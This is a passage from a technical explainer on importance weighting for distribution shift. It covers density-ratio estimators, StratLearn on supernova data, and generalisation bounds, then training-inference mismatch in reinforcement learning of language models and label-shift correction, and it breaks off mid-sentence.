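Each sum is a function that gives a point's average similarity to one dataset. If the two functions agree everywhere, the weighted source is as dense as the target around every point. (The norm is the one that belongs to the kernel's space of functions.)

KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, fits a weight function $\hat w(x)$ so that $\hat w(x)\,p_S(x)$ is close to $p_T(x)$. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

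$$\mathbb{E}_T\left[\log\frac{p_T(x)}{\hat w(x)\,p_S(x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_T\left[\log\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_T[\log\hat w(x)].$$

Only the last term depends on $\hat w$. KLIEP therefore maximises the average of $\log\hat w$ over the target examples, while keeping $\hat w$ non-negative and its average over the source examples equal to 1.

Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting, or uLSIF, minimises the squared error of the weights instead. Since $\mathbb{E}_S[\hat w(x)w(x)]=\mathbb{E}_T[\hat w(x)]$, the unknown true weights drop out:

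$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w(x)-w(x))^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S[\hat w(x)^2]-\mathbb{E}_T[\hat w(x)]+\text{constant}.$$

Both expectations on the right are averages over available data. With a penalty on large coefficients, the minimum has an explicit formula, which makes the method fast.

In the example of the young and old, all of these methods give the same weights. If the young get weight $a$ and the old get weight $b$, KLIEP maximises $0.5\log a+0.5\log b$ subject to $0.8a+0.2b=1$, while uLSIF (without its penalty) minimises $0.4a^2+0.1b^2-0.5a-0.5b$. Both give $a=0.625$ and $b=2.5$. The methods differ when the inputs can take so many values that almost every example is unique, because each method interpolates between examples differently.

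KLIEP failed to produce weights for the supernovae. The researchers also tried nearest-neighbour weights, which depend on how many target examples lie close to each source example. A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the data, so they applied the weights by drawing heavily weighted supernovae more often. The table gives the AUCs and those for weighted cross-validation.

| Weights from | Weighted resampling | Weighted cross-validation | Both |
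|---|---|---|---|
| uLSIF | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.923 | 0.897 | 0.914 |
| Classifier | 0.921 | 0.897 | 0.924 |

The choice of method can matter much more than this. Autenrieth and colleagues also predicted the quality scores of red wines from 11 chemical measurements, using a linear regression trained on white wines. Without weights, its mean squared error was 1.02. Classifier weights reduced the error to 0.66, but nearest-neighbour and uLSIF weights raised it to about 2.4, and KLIEP weights raised it to 3.97. Without scores for the red wines, there would have been no direct way to tell which weights to trust.

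### Weighted cross-validation

Weights can also help to choose between models. The usual tool is cross-validation, which splits the labelled data into parts, trains a model on all parts but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. On source data this estimates the source error, so it may favour the wrong model for the target. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed weighting the test losses:

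$$\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in\text{part }k}w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f_{-k}(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $f_{-k}$ is the model trained without part $k$. With the true weights, the estimate of the target error is almost unbiased. The small bias that remains comes from training on slightly less data than the final model will have.

Suppose model A errs on 5% of the young and 20% of the old, and model B errs on 9% of both. On the source, A's error rate is 8% and B's is 9%, so ordinary cross-validation picks A. Weighted cross-validation estimates 12.5% for A and 9% for B, so it picks B, which is better on the target.

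Even if a sufficiently complex model needs no weights, as some people argue, one still has to avoid making it too complex, and ordinary cross-validation is a heavily biased way to choose its complexity, according to *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. Weighted cross-validation can't be used to choose the weights, because it requires them.

In the supernova test, weighted cross-validation was used to choose among 40 settings of the random forest. With nearest-neighbour or classifier weights and no resampling, the chosen forest had an AUC of 0.897, slightly lower than with no correction. The weighted test losses probably depended on so few supernovae that the choice was mostly due to noise.

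### Five strata instead of weights

StratLearn relies on the result from the first section that source and target examples with equal propensity scores have the same joint distribution of inputs and output. Exactly equal scores are too rare to train on, so it groups similar ones:

1. Pool the source and target examples, and fit a logistic regression on all the inputs to estimate each example's propensity score.
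2. Sort the pool by score and cut it into five strata of equal size, with the highest scores in stratum 1.
3. In each stratum, train a model on the source examples and use it to predict the outputs of the target examples.
4. If a stratum has too few source examples, add those of neighbouring strata before training.

The use of five strata goes back to the statistician William Cochran, who found in 1968 that five strata remove at least 90% of the bias for many continuous distributions. Some shift remains within each stratum because the propensity scores there still vary.

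In return, StratLearn is less sensitive than importance weighting to errors in the scores. Suppose a faint source supernova has a true score of 0.004, and the regression estimates 0.002. Its importance weight, adjusted for sample sizes, rises from 14 to 27. In StratLearn, the same error may have no effect, because the supernova probably stays in the same stratum.

The strata also provide a check on the scores, because good scores should give each input similar distributions in the source and target within each stratum. One measure of similarity is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between an input's source and target averages divided by its standard deviation. For both redshift and brightness, it fell from above 1 before stratification to below 0.2 in stratum 1. Averaged over all 102 inputs, it fell from 0.114 to 0.034 in stratum 1 but only to 0.103 in stratum 2.

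Because the data are simulated, the researchers were also able to compare the true types for StratLearn and STACCATO, an earlier method that estimated the scores from redshift and brightness alone.

| Share of Type Ia | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| StratLearn, stratum 1 | 54% | 54% |
| StratLearn, stratum 2 | 23% | 22% |
| STACCATO, stratum 1 | 45% | 34% |
| STACCATO, stratum 2 | 82% | 24% |

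The propensity score used only two inputs, so supernovae in the same stratum could still differ in their light curves, which also affected selection. STACCATO reached an AUC of 0.94, but it added artificial training examples and used some target labels that astronomers wouldn't have in practice.

Astronomers with real data can't compare the true types in the source and target, but they can compare the predicted ones. With StratLearn, the classifier labelled 56% of the target supernovae in stratum 1 as Type Ia, close to the source's 54%. With STACCATO, the figures were 33% for the target and 45% for the source. This check is useful because it concentrates on the inputs that matter for the prediction. But like any check without target labels, it can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and types.

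### Twenty-four labelled supernovae for 12,766 unlabelled ones

The five strata contain about 4,264 supernovae each, but the source supernovae are very unevenly spread over them.

| Stratum | Source supernovae | Target supernovae |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 958 | 3,306 |
| 2 | 120 | 4,144 |
| 3 to 5 | 24 | 12,766 |

Strata 3, 4 and 5 contain 63% of the target supernovae but only 13, 7 and 4 source supernovae. Autenrieth and colleagues merged these few source supernovae with the 120 from stratum 2. The classifier for strata 3 to 5 therefore learned from at most 144 examples, most of which had higher propensity scores than the supernovae it had to classify.

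The theorem about equal scores doesn't justify this step, and strata 3 to 5 had too few source examples for anyone to check the balance of the inputs there. The step worked anyway. The overall AUC of 0.958 means that the classifier wrongly ranked 4.2% of the target's pairs of one Type Ia and one other supernova. Pairs with both supernovae in strata 3 to 5 make up 28% of these, so even if every error had occurred among them, the classifier would still have ranked about 85% of them correctly.

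A likely reason is that faint supernovae are much more like those in stratum 2 than like the bright ones in stratum 1. Type Ia supernovae make up 14% of the target's strata 3 to 5, which is closer to the 23% in source stratum 2 than to the 54% in source stratum 1. Most of StratLearn's advantage may therefore come from leaving out the 958 bright supernovae when predicting the types of faint ones. That requires the relation between light curves and types to carry over from moderately faint supernovae to very faint ones. It did in this simulation, but it might carry over less well in real data.

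StratLearn also did well on an older version of the simulation, which had a bug that made the classification easier. Strata 3, 4 and 5 had 9, 2 and 0 source supernovae, and StratLearn reached 0.977, compared with 0.942 for the best weights and 0.981 for a representative training set. On the wine data, it did slightly worse than classifier weights, with an error of 0.72 compared with 0.66. There, 1,298 of the 1,599 red wines fell into a stratum with no white wines.

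Thin overlap also explains why weighting recovered so little on the supernovae. To match the target, the 4 source supernovae in stratum 5 must make up 21% of the weighted sample, which requires an average weight of about 58. If all supernovae in a stratum had the same weight, the mean squared weight would be 23.4, and the 1,102 source supernovae would have an effective sample size of only 47. Weights that vary within strata would lower this number further.

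### How the cost of weighting grows

The mean squared weight also appears in the theory. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, bounded the target error of a model by its weighted source error. For a fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, and known weights no larger than $M$, with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_T\le\hat R_w+\frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

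Here $R_T$ is the target error, $\hat R_w$ is the weighted average loss on $n$ source examples, and $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is the mean squared weight. Dividing $n$ by this mean gives the effective sample size, so the last term is the same as it would be for that many unweighted examples.

With the supernova figures ($n=1{,}102$, $M=58$, a second moment of 23.4 and $\delta=0.05$), the two extra terms add up to 0.46, so the bound allows the true error rate to be up to 46 percentage points above the weighted estimate. Without any shift, the margin would be 7.6 points. Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Under mild conditions, there is a fixed positive probability that for some model the weighted estimate is wrong by at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]-1)/4n}$, so even a tighter upper bound would have to depend on the second moment.

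The second moment can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. If the inputs are independent in both source and target, the weight of an example is the product of one weight per input, and

$$\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]=\mathbb{E}_S[w_1^2]\times\mathbb{E}_S[w_2^2]\times\dots\times\mathbb{E}_S[w_d^2].$$

In the example of the young and old, age alone gives a second moment of 1.5625. Suppose the people also differ in other characteristics that are independent of age and of one another, each split 80/20 in the source and 50/50 in the target.

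| Characteristics | Second moment | What 1,000 examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 640 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 410 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 107 |
| 10 | 87 | 12 |
| 20 | 7,523 | less than 1 |

With 20 characteristics, the combinations that matter most in the target are so rare in the source that 1,000 examples will probably include none of them. The effective sample size calculated from the actual weights would then be too high, because it can never fall below 1. Small differences across many inputs add up in the same way. If each of $d$ independent inputs is normally distributed with the same spread in the source and target, but its means differ by 0.3 standard deviations, the second moment of the weights is $e^{0.09d}$, or about 90 for 50 inputs. Real inputs are usually correlated, which often slows this growth.

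Extra inputs can do harm even if they have the same distribution in source and target. Autenrieth and colleagues showed this by estimating the redshifts of galaxies from five measurements of their light, then adding 10 or 50 columns of random noise. The noise doesn't change the true weights, but it makes them harder to estimate. StratLearn gave the best results in all three settings, and its advantage over weighting grew with the number of columns. The strata hardly changed. Stratum 5 contained 135 of the 4,000 source galaxies with 5 inputs and 132 with 55.

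### Weights without an upper limit

The bound above is useless if there is no largest weight, which is common with continuous inputs. Cortes and colleagues proved another bound that needs only a finite second moment. It holds for all models in a class at once:

$$R_T\le\hat R_w+2^{5/4}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]}\left(\frac{p\log(2en/p)+\log(4/\delta)}{n}\right)^{3/8}.$$

The number $p$ measures how flexible the class is. Because the exponent is 3/8 rather than the usual 1/2, halving the margin takes more than six times as much data instead of four (ignoring the logarithm).

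Unbounded weights needn't be a problem. If the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density $-\log x$, the weight goes to infinity as $x$ approaches 0, but the weights' second moment is only 2, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of 500. But if both distributions are normal and the source's standard deviation is less than about 0.71 times the target's, the second moment is infinite. In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, the weighted classifier learned successfully when this ratio was 0.75, but when it was 0.3 the classifier was still wrong nearly half the time after 5,000 training examples.

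These bounds assume that someone knows the weights. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, studied how to estimate weights that have no upper limit. They first estimate a relative weight, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target:

$$\phi(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,p_S(x)+\alpha\,p_T(x)}=\frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x)+1-\alpha}.$$

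The relative weight never exceeds $1/\alpha$, because the target is part of the mixture. The researchers cap the estimate slightly below that limit and convert it to an ordinary weight with $w=(1-\alpha)\phi/(1-\alpha\phi)$. The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors near the limit. With $\alpha=1/2$, relative weights of 1.97 and 1.98 correspond to ordinary weights of 66 and 99.

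Their theory assumes that the weights have a finite moment of some order greater than two, and that both the relative weight and the relation to be learned are smooth. If all moments are finite and there are enough unlabelled examples, the final regression converges almost as fast as it would with known weights. For the least smooth relative weights that the theory allows, the number of unlabelled examples needed for this grows with the square of the number of labelled ones, so an astronomer with ten times as many spectra would need a hundred times as many light curves.

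### Weighting fewer inputs

If the source and target differ in an input unrelated to the output, correcting the difference makes the weights vary more, which adds noise and removes no bias. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* therefore computes weights from a few learned features. The weight for a given set of feature values is the average of the ordinary weights of all source examples with those values, so variation from irrelevant inputs disappears.

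The main assumptions are that the output depends on the inputs only through the features and that the weights lie between two positive constants. The paper's bound on the excess error then shrinks roughly like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\beta$ measures smoothness. Without the features, $d$ would be the number of inputs.

 With $\beta=2$, sixteen times as much data would halve the bound for 4 features but cut it by only 5% for 102 inputs.

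The paper also calculates how much weighting by a single irrelevant input increases the excess error. Suppose the input is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and has density $1+\tau(2x-1)$ in the target. In a simple model, weighting by it multiplies the leading term of the excess error by $1+\tau^2/3$. For $\tau=0.9$ the factor is 1.27, and weighting by ten such inputs would make the excess error about eleven times as large.

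In experiments on six datasets, weights based on learned features gave the highest average accuracy of four variants. On one artificial dataset, accuracy was 91% with these weights, 85% with the same features and no weights, and 82% with the same features and weights based on the original inputs. On product photographs from Amazon, where good features were already available, the method reached 86%, while a network pretrained on a large image collection reached 96% without any adaptation. The learned features may have lost information that mattered for the prediction, or the photographs may not have satisfied covariate shift.

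### Averaging over strengths of weighting

Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 reduces their noise, but the best power depends on unknowns such as how wrong the model is. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* avoids choosing one power by fitting a linear regression for each of several, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and averaging the fitted models.

The method decides how much each model counts by comparing the averaged predictions on the target inputs with those of the fully weighted model, which has little bias but a lot of noise. This comparison alone would always favour the fully weighted model, so the method also penalises noise that the average shares with that model.

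The theory assumes a linear model with a fixed number of inputs and bounded weights that are estimated accurately enough. If the true relation isn't linear, the excess error approaches that of the best average of the candidate models. If it is linear, every power of the weights leads to the right model with enough data, and weighting only adds noise. In this case, with a penalty that grows with the sample size, the average concentrates on powers near 0.

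The researchers tested the method on US birth records, predicting birth weights in 2024 from a few labelled births in 2016. In each repetition, they measured how far each method's mean squared error exceeded the best method's. With 50 labelled births, the average excess was 0.0103 kg² for model averaging, 0.0112 for no weights and 0.0142 for full weights. With 200, the figures were 0.0005, 0.0009 and 0.0010. These differences are small compared with the variance of birth weights, which is roughly 0.3 kg². At all four sample sizes, full weighting did worse than no weighting, presumably because the relation was close to linear or because the births of 2016 and 2024 differed too little for the benefit of the correction to outweigh the noise it added.

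## Reinforcement learning of language models, where the weights are known exactly

In the survey and supernova examples, researchers had to estimate the weights, so a poor result could come from wrong weights or from the noise that even correct weights add. In reinforcement learning of language models, the software records each example's probability under the source and target distributions, so researchers can compute the weights exactly, and the main question is how much noise they add.

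### Two engines for one model

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many problems, a program rewards the correct answers, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make rewarded answers more likely. If $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of writing the answer $y$ and $R(y)$ is the reward, the parameters move in the direction of the gradient

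$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

This is an average over answers drawn from $\pi$. Most systems, however, use two programs. An inference engine generates the answers quickly, and a training engine recomputes the token probabilities and calculates the gradient. Both load the same parameters and should compute the same function, but they round differently.

The usual number format, BF16, has no numbers between 1 and 1.0078. If you add 0.003 to 1, the result rounds down to 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. The engines split their sums among processors in different ways, so they add in different orders and get different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives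 an example from an 8-billion-parameter model. After "The problem states", the inference engine's most likely token was "that", while the training engine gave a 56% probability to a colon followed by line breaks.

The inference engine's distribution $\mu$ is the source, and the training engine's distribution $\pi$ is the target. Ignorability holds by construction because an answer's reward doesn't depend on which engine generated it. Overlap also holds, at least formally, because both engines assign every token a nonzero probability.

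### The ratio for a token and for a whole answer

Let $p_t$ be the training engine's probability for token $t$, given the text before it, and $q_t$ the inference engine's. The weights for one token and for an answer of $T$ tokens are

$$k_t=\frac{p_t}{q_t},\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}=k_1\times k_2\times\dots\times k_T.$$

Weighting each answer by $\rho$ makes the gradient unbiased, but small per-token differences multiply over a long answer. If the training engine gave every token 0.1% less probability than the inference engine did, a 5,000-token answer would have a weight of $0.999^{5000}=0.007$.

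In practice, some token ratios are above 1 and others are below, so they partly cancel when multiplied. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, and each ratio averages 1. The mean squared weight of an answer with $T$ tokens is $e^{0.0004T}$, and the effective sample size is the number of answers divided by this value.

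| Tokens per answer | Mean squared weight | What 1,000 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04 | 961 |
| 1,000 | 1.49 | 670 |
| 5,000 | 7.4 | 135 |
| 20,000 | 2,981 | less than 1 |

These numbers are realistic. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) measured an average absolute difference of 0.013 between the two engines' log-probabilities for one model, and their training runs allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens. They also found that the differences don't cancel completely. The inference engine more often draws tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the training engine does, so the recorded ratios tend to be below 1.

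Most systems therefore weight each token's part of the gradient by $k_t$ alone. This is far less noisy, but it leaves the distribution of the preceding text uncorrected. Suppose an answer has two tokens and starts with A or B. The inference engine writes A half the time, the training engine would write it 60% of the time, and they agree on what follows. The token weights are 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for every second token. But second tokens that follow A make up 50% of the sample and should make up 60%, so they need a weight of 1.2 as well. The whole-answer ratio gives them that weight. (The text after a token also affects the reward, and token weights leave its distribution uncorrected too.)

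*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of the uncorrected gradient by $2B\Delta T^2$ for a text of $T$ tokens. $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the engines' distributions for a single token, and $B$ limits the gradient of one token's log-probability. The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the distribution of the preceding text can drift a little further with every token, and that drift affects each of the $T$ tokens. Exact token weights would remove only a part of the bound that grows in proportion to $T$. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual error may grow more slowly.

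### How noisy exact weights are

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured token ratios on a mixture-of-experts model. At each layer, such a model sends a token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which experts it chooses. Before training, the two engines chose different experts at an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers, and they agreed at every layer for only 8% of the tokens examined.

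The researchers separated the size of the disagreement from the model's confidence in the token. They defined a displacement factor, which is the training engine's odds for the token divided by the inference engine's odds:

$$d_t=\frac{p_t/(1-p_t)}{q_t/(1-q_t)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k_t=p_t+(1-p_t)\,d_t.$$

With $d_t=3$, the weight is 2.6 for a token with probability 0.2 but only 1.02 for one with probability 0.99.

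After reinforcement learning, the displacement factor had a mean of 7.07 and a mean square of 9.2 million over about 511,000 tokens. Most tokens have probabilities near 1, which shrinks the effect on the weights, but the mean square of $(1-p_t)d_t$ was still 22.9. As in the bound of Cortes and colleagues, the second moment determines the noise. If no token's gradient is longer than $b$ and the $n$ tokens are independent, the mean squared error of the exactly weighted gradient is at most

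$$\frac{b^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[k_t^2].$$

This is more than twenty times the bound without weights, for which the expectation is 1. The comparison covers noise but not the bias of an uncorrected gradient.

The two averages depend on very few tokens. The largest displacement factor must be at least the mean square divided by the mean, which is 1.3 million, so a single token supplied more than a third of the mean. The measurement may also overstate the noise in ordinary training, because Yu and colleagues used a later version of the model to score answers written by an earlier one. The later version's inference engine would rarely have generated tokens to which it assigned almost no probability. Exact weights still caused trouble during training, when the length of the gradient peaked at about 70 on average, compared with 2.5 without weights.

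### Caps and masks

The simplest remedy is to cap the weight at a constant, often 2, so that $k_t$ becomes $\min(k_t,2)$. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains models to act as agents, scales each token's loss by a capped ratio of this kind. The cap limits the noise but gives too little weight to tokens whose probability is much higher under the training engine than under the inference engine.

Masking instead sets a weight to zero if it falls outside an interval. IcePop, for example, keeps only the weights between 0.5 and 5. The tokens on which the engines disagree most therefore contribute nothing to the gradient.

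Both rules act mainly on tokens with low probability, because the same displacement hardly changes the weight of a confident token. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of $\log d_t$ varied by less than a factor of two across confidence levels, so they capped $d_t$ instead, at $1+\lambda$. Substituting this into the formula for $k_t$ gives the weight

$$\min\{k_t,\;1+\lambda(1-p_t)\}.$$

They chose $\lambda=2.3$ and stopped tightening the cap once $1-p_t$ fell below 0.005, below which the cap would respond to rounding error in the stored probabilities. The table shows the weights for a displacement factor of 10.

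| Probability $p_t$ | Exact weight | Capped at 2 | Masked outside 0.5–5 | Confidence-dependent cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.2 | 2 | 0 | 2.84 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 | 1.92 |
| 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.02 |

The confidence-dependent cap is looser than the fixed one for unlikely tokens and tighter for likely ones. It therefore introduces more bias on confident tokens but less on uncertain ones, where several continuations are plausible. In a calculation on the untrained model, the confidence-dependent cap had an overall bias of 0.0064, compared with 0.0078 for the fixed cap.

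Yu and colleagues then trained three mixture-of-experts models on school maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on five maths benchmarks, over three training runs.

| Token weights | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Capped at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
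| Masked outside 0.5–5 | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Confidence-dependent cap | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Exact weights beat no weights on two of the three models, despite the much worse bound. The confidence-dependent cap scored highest on all three, but its lead over masking was less than one point. On Qwen1.5-MoE, that lead also depended on the choice of $\lambda$, because all seven other values tested scored below masking. The other two models are a fairer test because $\lambda$ stayed fixed, although the competing methods ran with default settings throughout.

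It matters which tokens a cap affects. A fixed cap of 1.13 changed 4.3% of the tokens in the Qwen1.5-MoE runs, about as many as the confidence-dependent cap, yet average accuracy fell to 8.9%. Adding a lower limit that raised small weights reduced accuracy further, to 6.0%. Small weights add almost no noise, so raising them introduces bias with little reduction in noise.

These answers had at most 1,024 tokens, which limits how far the preceding text can drift. Even so, whole answers were hard to correct. Yu and colleagues discarded 95% of the answers when they kept only those whose ratio $\rho$ lay between 0.5 and 2.

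### Should one correct the mismatch or remove it?

Even perfect weights correct the gradient only for the training engine, but people will use the finished model on an inference engine. The weighting therefore targets a slightly different distribution from the one on which the model has to work. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the deployment gap in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* and argue for removing the mismatch between the engines at its source.

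Their remedy is FP16, another 16-bit number format. It uses three more bits for precision than BF16, so the smallest number above 1 that it can represent is 1.00098 instead of 1.0078. But it covers a much smaller range, and trainers must temporarily scale up small gradients to keep them from rounding to zero. With FP16, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller.

Qi and colleagues tested this on 1,460 maths problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100%. With BF16 and no correction for the mismatch, accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and then collapsed. Capping the token weights delayed the collapse, and accuracy reached 82%. Masking by the whole-answer ratio prevented the collapse, and accuracy reached 95%, but learning was slow. With FP16, accuracy reached 99%, even with plain whole-answer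 weights and no cap, because the ratios stayed close to 1.

FP16 did not help everywhere. In the benchmark comparison by Yu and colleagues, it scored 31.0%, 36.1% and 68.5%, almost the same as no correction. They point out that higher precision doesn't force the engines to select the same experts. Their runs were also short, and the uncorrected ones never collapsed, so the comparison could not test whether FP16 prevents collapse.

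Zhang and colleagues saw an FP16 run collapse much like a BF16 one. They regard the mismatch as an optimisation problem, because it grew along with gradient noise during training and smaller parameter updates kept it low. On models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the average answer length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. Their schedule starts halving the update size at about 1.8 times that step and repeats until it reaches a tenth of the original. This prevented collapse on both models, and also on the smaller one with FP16. However, the factor of 1.8 comes from the same two models, and on the smaller one, starting at step 250 instead of 204 was too late.

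*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduced VeXact, an inference engine that gives exactly the same probabilities as the training engine, so that runs with and without the mismatch could be compared. With an ordinary inference engine, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280, then its reward on test problems fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact and otherwise the same training, the reward rose to 0.53, so the mismatch was enough to cause the decline.

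VeXact also provides a benchmark for weighting, much as a model trained on target data does. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a run that capped the token weights and rejected whole answers with too much accumulated mismatch came close to the VeXact run. Neither step exactly corrects the distribution of the preceding text, but rejection removes the answers where that distribution has probably drifted furthest.

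Zhu and colleagues found that weights helped less on a larger model. Without correction, their 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a maths competition peaked near step 220, then fell from 34% to 2%. Capped token weights delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. A combination of four corrections, which also made the training engine reuse the inference engine's choice of experts, prevented the collapse when started at step 200. This run reached 35.8%, close to the 36.7% of a run with no mismatch, but each training step took 35–47% longer.

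Until recently, the objection to removing the mismatch completely was that it slowed training. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training framework, makes the two engines' probabilities identical in supported configurations but reduces throughput, and Zhu and colleagues measured steps 7 to 11 times longer with VeXact. Their own system, UniMatch, avoids most of this slowdown. Where possible, it has each processor compute complete sums, so that no partial sums need adding. Elsewhere it converts numbers to integers before adding them, because the order of addition doesn't affect an integer sum. The two engines gave identical probabilities for all 16.6 billion tokens of a 300-step run, and a step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as usual. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also made the probabilities identical, with 3% more time per token for writing answers and up to 18% more for a whole training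 step.

Both systems trained stably in BF16, while training with the ordinary engines collapsed. Low precision therefore seems to destabilize training through the mismatch, which FP16 is one way to reduce. The results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' observation that the mismatch grows during training, but UniMatch needed no special schedule over its 300 steps. The evidence for UniMatch comes from a single run, so the result may not hold for other models or longer training.

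Some systems still need weights even when the engines are identical. To save time, many systems keep generating answers while the training engine updates the model, so some answers come from an older version. The ratio between the old and new probabilities then reflects a real change in the model, which better arithmetic cannot remove.

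## Changed disease rates and self-chosen ratings, where selection depends on the outcome

In the cases so far, an example's chance of being in the source depended mostly on its inputs, but it can also depend on the outcome. For example, a hospital sees more pneumonia in January than in August, and people are more likely to rate films they enjoyed. Weights based on the inputs can't fully correct this kind of selection, because two cases with the same inputs but different outcomes need different weights. If selection depends on the outcome alone, which is called label shift, unlabelled target data are enough to find the weights. These data usually aren't enough if selection also depends on other things, as it does with ratings.

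### From test results to an illness rate

Suppose a test detects 90% of ill people and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. In the source, 10% of people are ill. Nobody knows how many are ill in the target, but 34% of people there test positive. Under label shift the test has the same detection and false-alarm rates in both populations, so the share $q$ of ill people in the target must satisfy

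$$0.9q+0.1(1-q)=0.34,$$

which gives $q=0.3$. Ill people in the source therefore get weight $0.3/0.1=3$, and healthy people get $0.7/0.9=0.78$.

As in the spam example, the same weights correct individual predictions without retraining. In the source, 9% of people are ill and test positive, and 9% are healthy and test positive, so a positive test means a 50% chance of illness. In the target, the weighted values are $0.5\times3=1.5$ for ill and $0.5\times0.78=0.39$ for healthy, so the chance of illness rises to $1.5/1.89$, or 79%.

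Assuming covariate shift gives a different answer from the same data. In the target, the chance of illness would still be 50% after a positive test and 1.2% after a negative one, so the illness rate would be $0.34\times50\%+0.66\times1.2\%=17.8\%$ instead of 30%. Weighting with a source-versus-target classifier also gives 17.8%, because it assumes covariate shift. The test results alone aren't enough to determine which figure is right.

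Knowing how the data came about helps in choosing between label shift and covariate shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, argue that assuming label shift is reasonable when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. An epidemic makes the disease more common but doesn't change the symptoms it causes. When the inputs cause the outcome, covariate shift is the more natural assumption.

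Additional inputs can show that the label shift assumption is wrong. Suppose 60% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in the source have a fever. If label shift holds and 30% of the target is ill, 32% of the target should have a fever. If 45% do, either the disease has changed or something else is causing fevers. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this check, which compares the weighted source inputs with the target inputs. A good match doesn't prove label shift, since covariate shift is compatible with any target inputs that also occur in the source.

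### The confusion matrix

With more than two outcomes, the single equation becomes a system of equations. Take any classifier and let $\hat y$ be its prediction. Under label shift, each outcome leads to the same mix of predictions in source and target, so

$$p_T(\hat y=i)=\sum_j p_S(\hat y=i,\,y=j)\,w_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{p_T(y=j)}{p_S(y=j)}.$$

The left side is the share of target examples that the classifier assigns to class $i$, which requires no labels. The probabilities on the right form the confusion matrix, which one estimates by comparing predictions with true outcomes on held-out source data. In the example,

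$$\begin{pmatrix}0.34\\0.66\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0.09\\0.01&0.81\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0.78\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the predicted shares by the inverse of the confusion matrix gives the weights. This works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, because the matrix records its mistakes.

Every class in the target must also occur in the source, which is the overlap condition for outcomes, and the confusion matrix must have an inverse. If a test comes back positive for half of the ill and half of the healthy, its confusion matrix has no inverse, since half of a population would test positive whatever its illness rate.

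A test that is only slightly informative satisfies the condition but gives very noisy estimates, because the equation for $q$ divides by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates. With 1,000 people in the target, the share of positive tests has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Dividing by $0.9-0.1$ gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the illness rate. If the test detected 55% of cases with 45% false alarms, we would divide by 0.1, and the standard error would be about 16 points.

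Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound. With $n$ held-out source examples, $m$ target examples and $k$ classes, and with high probability once $n$ is large enough,

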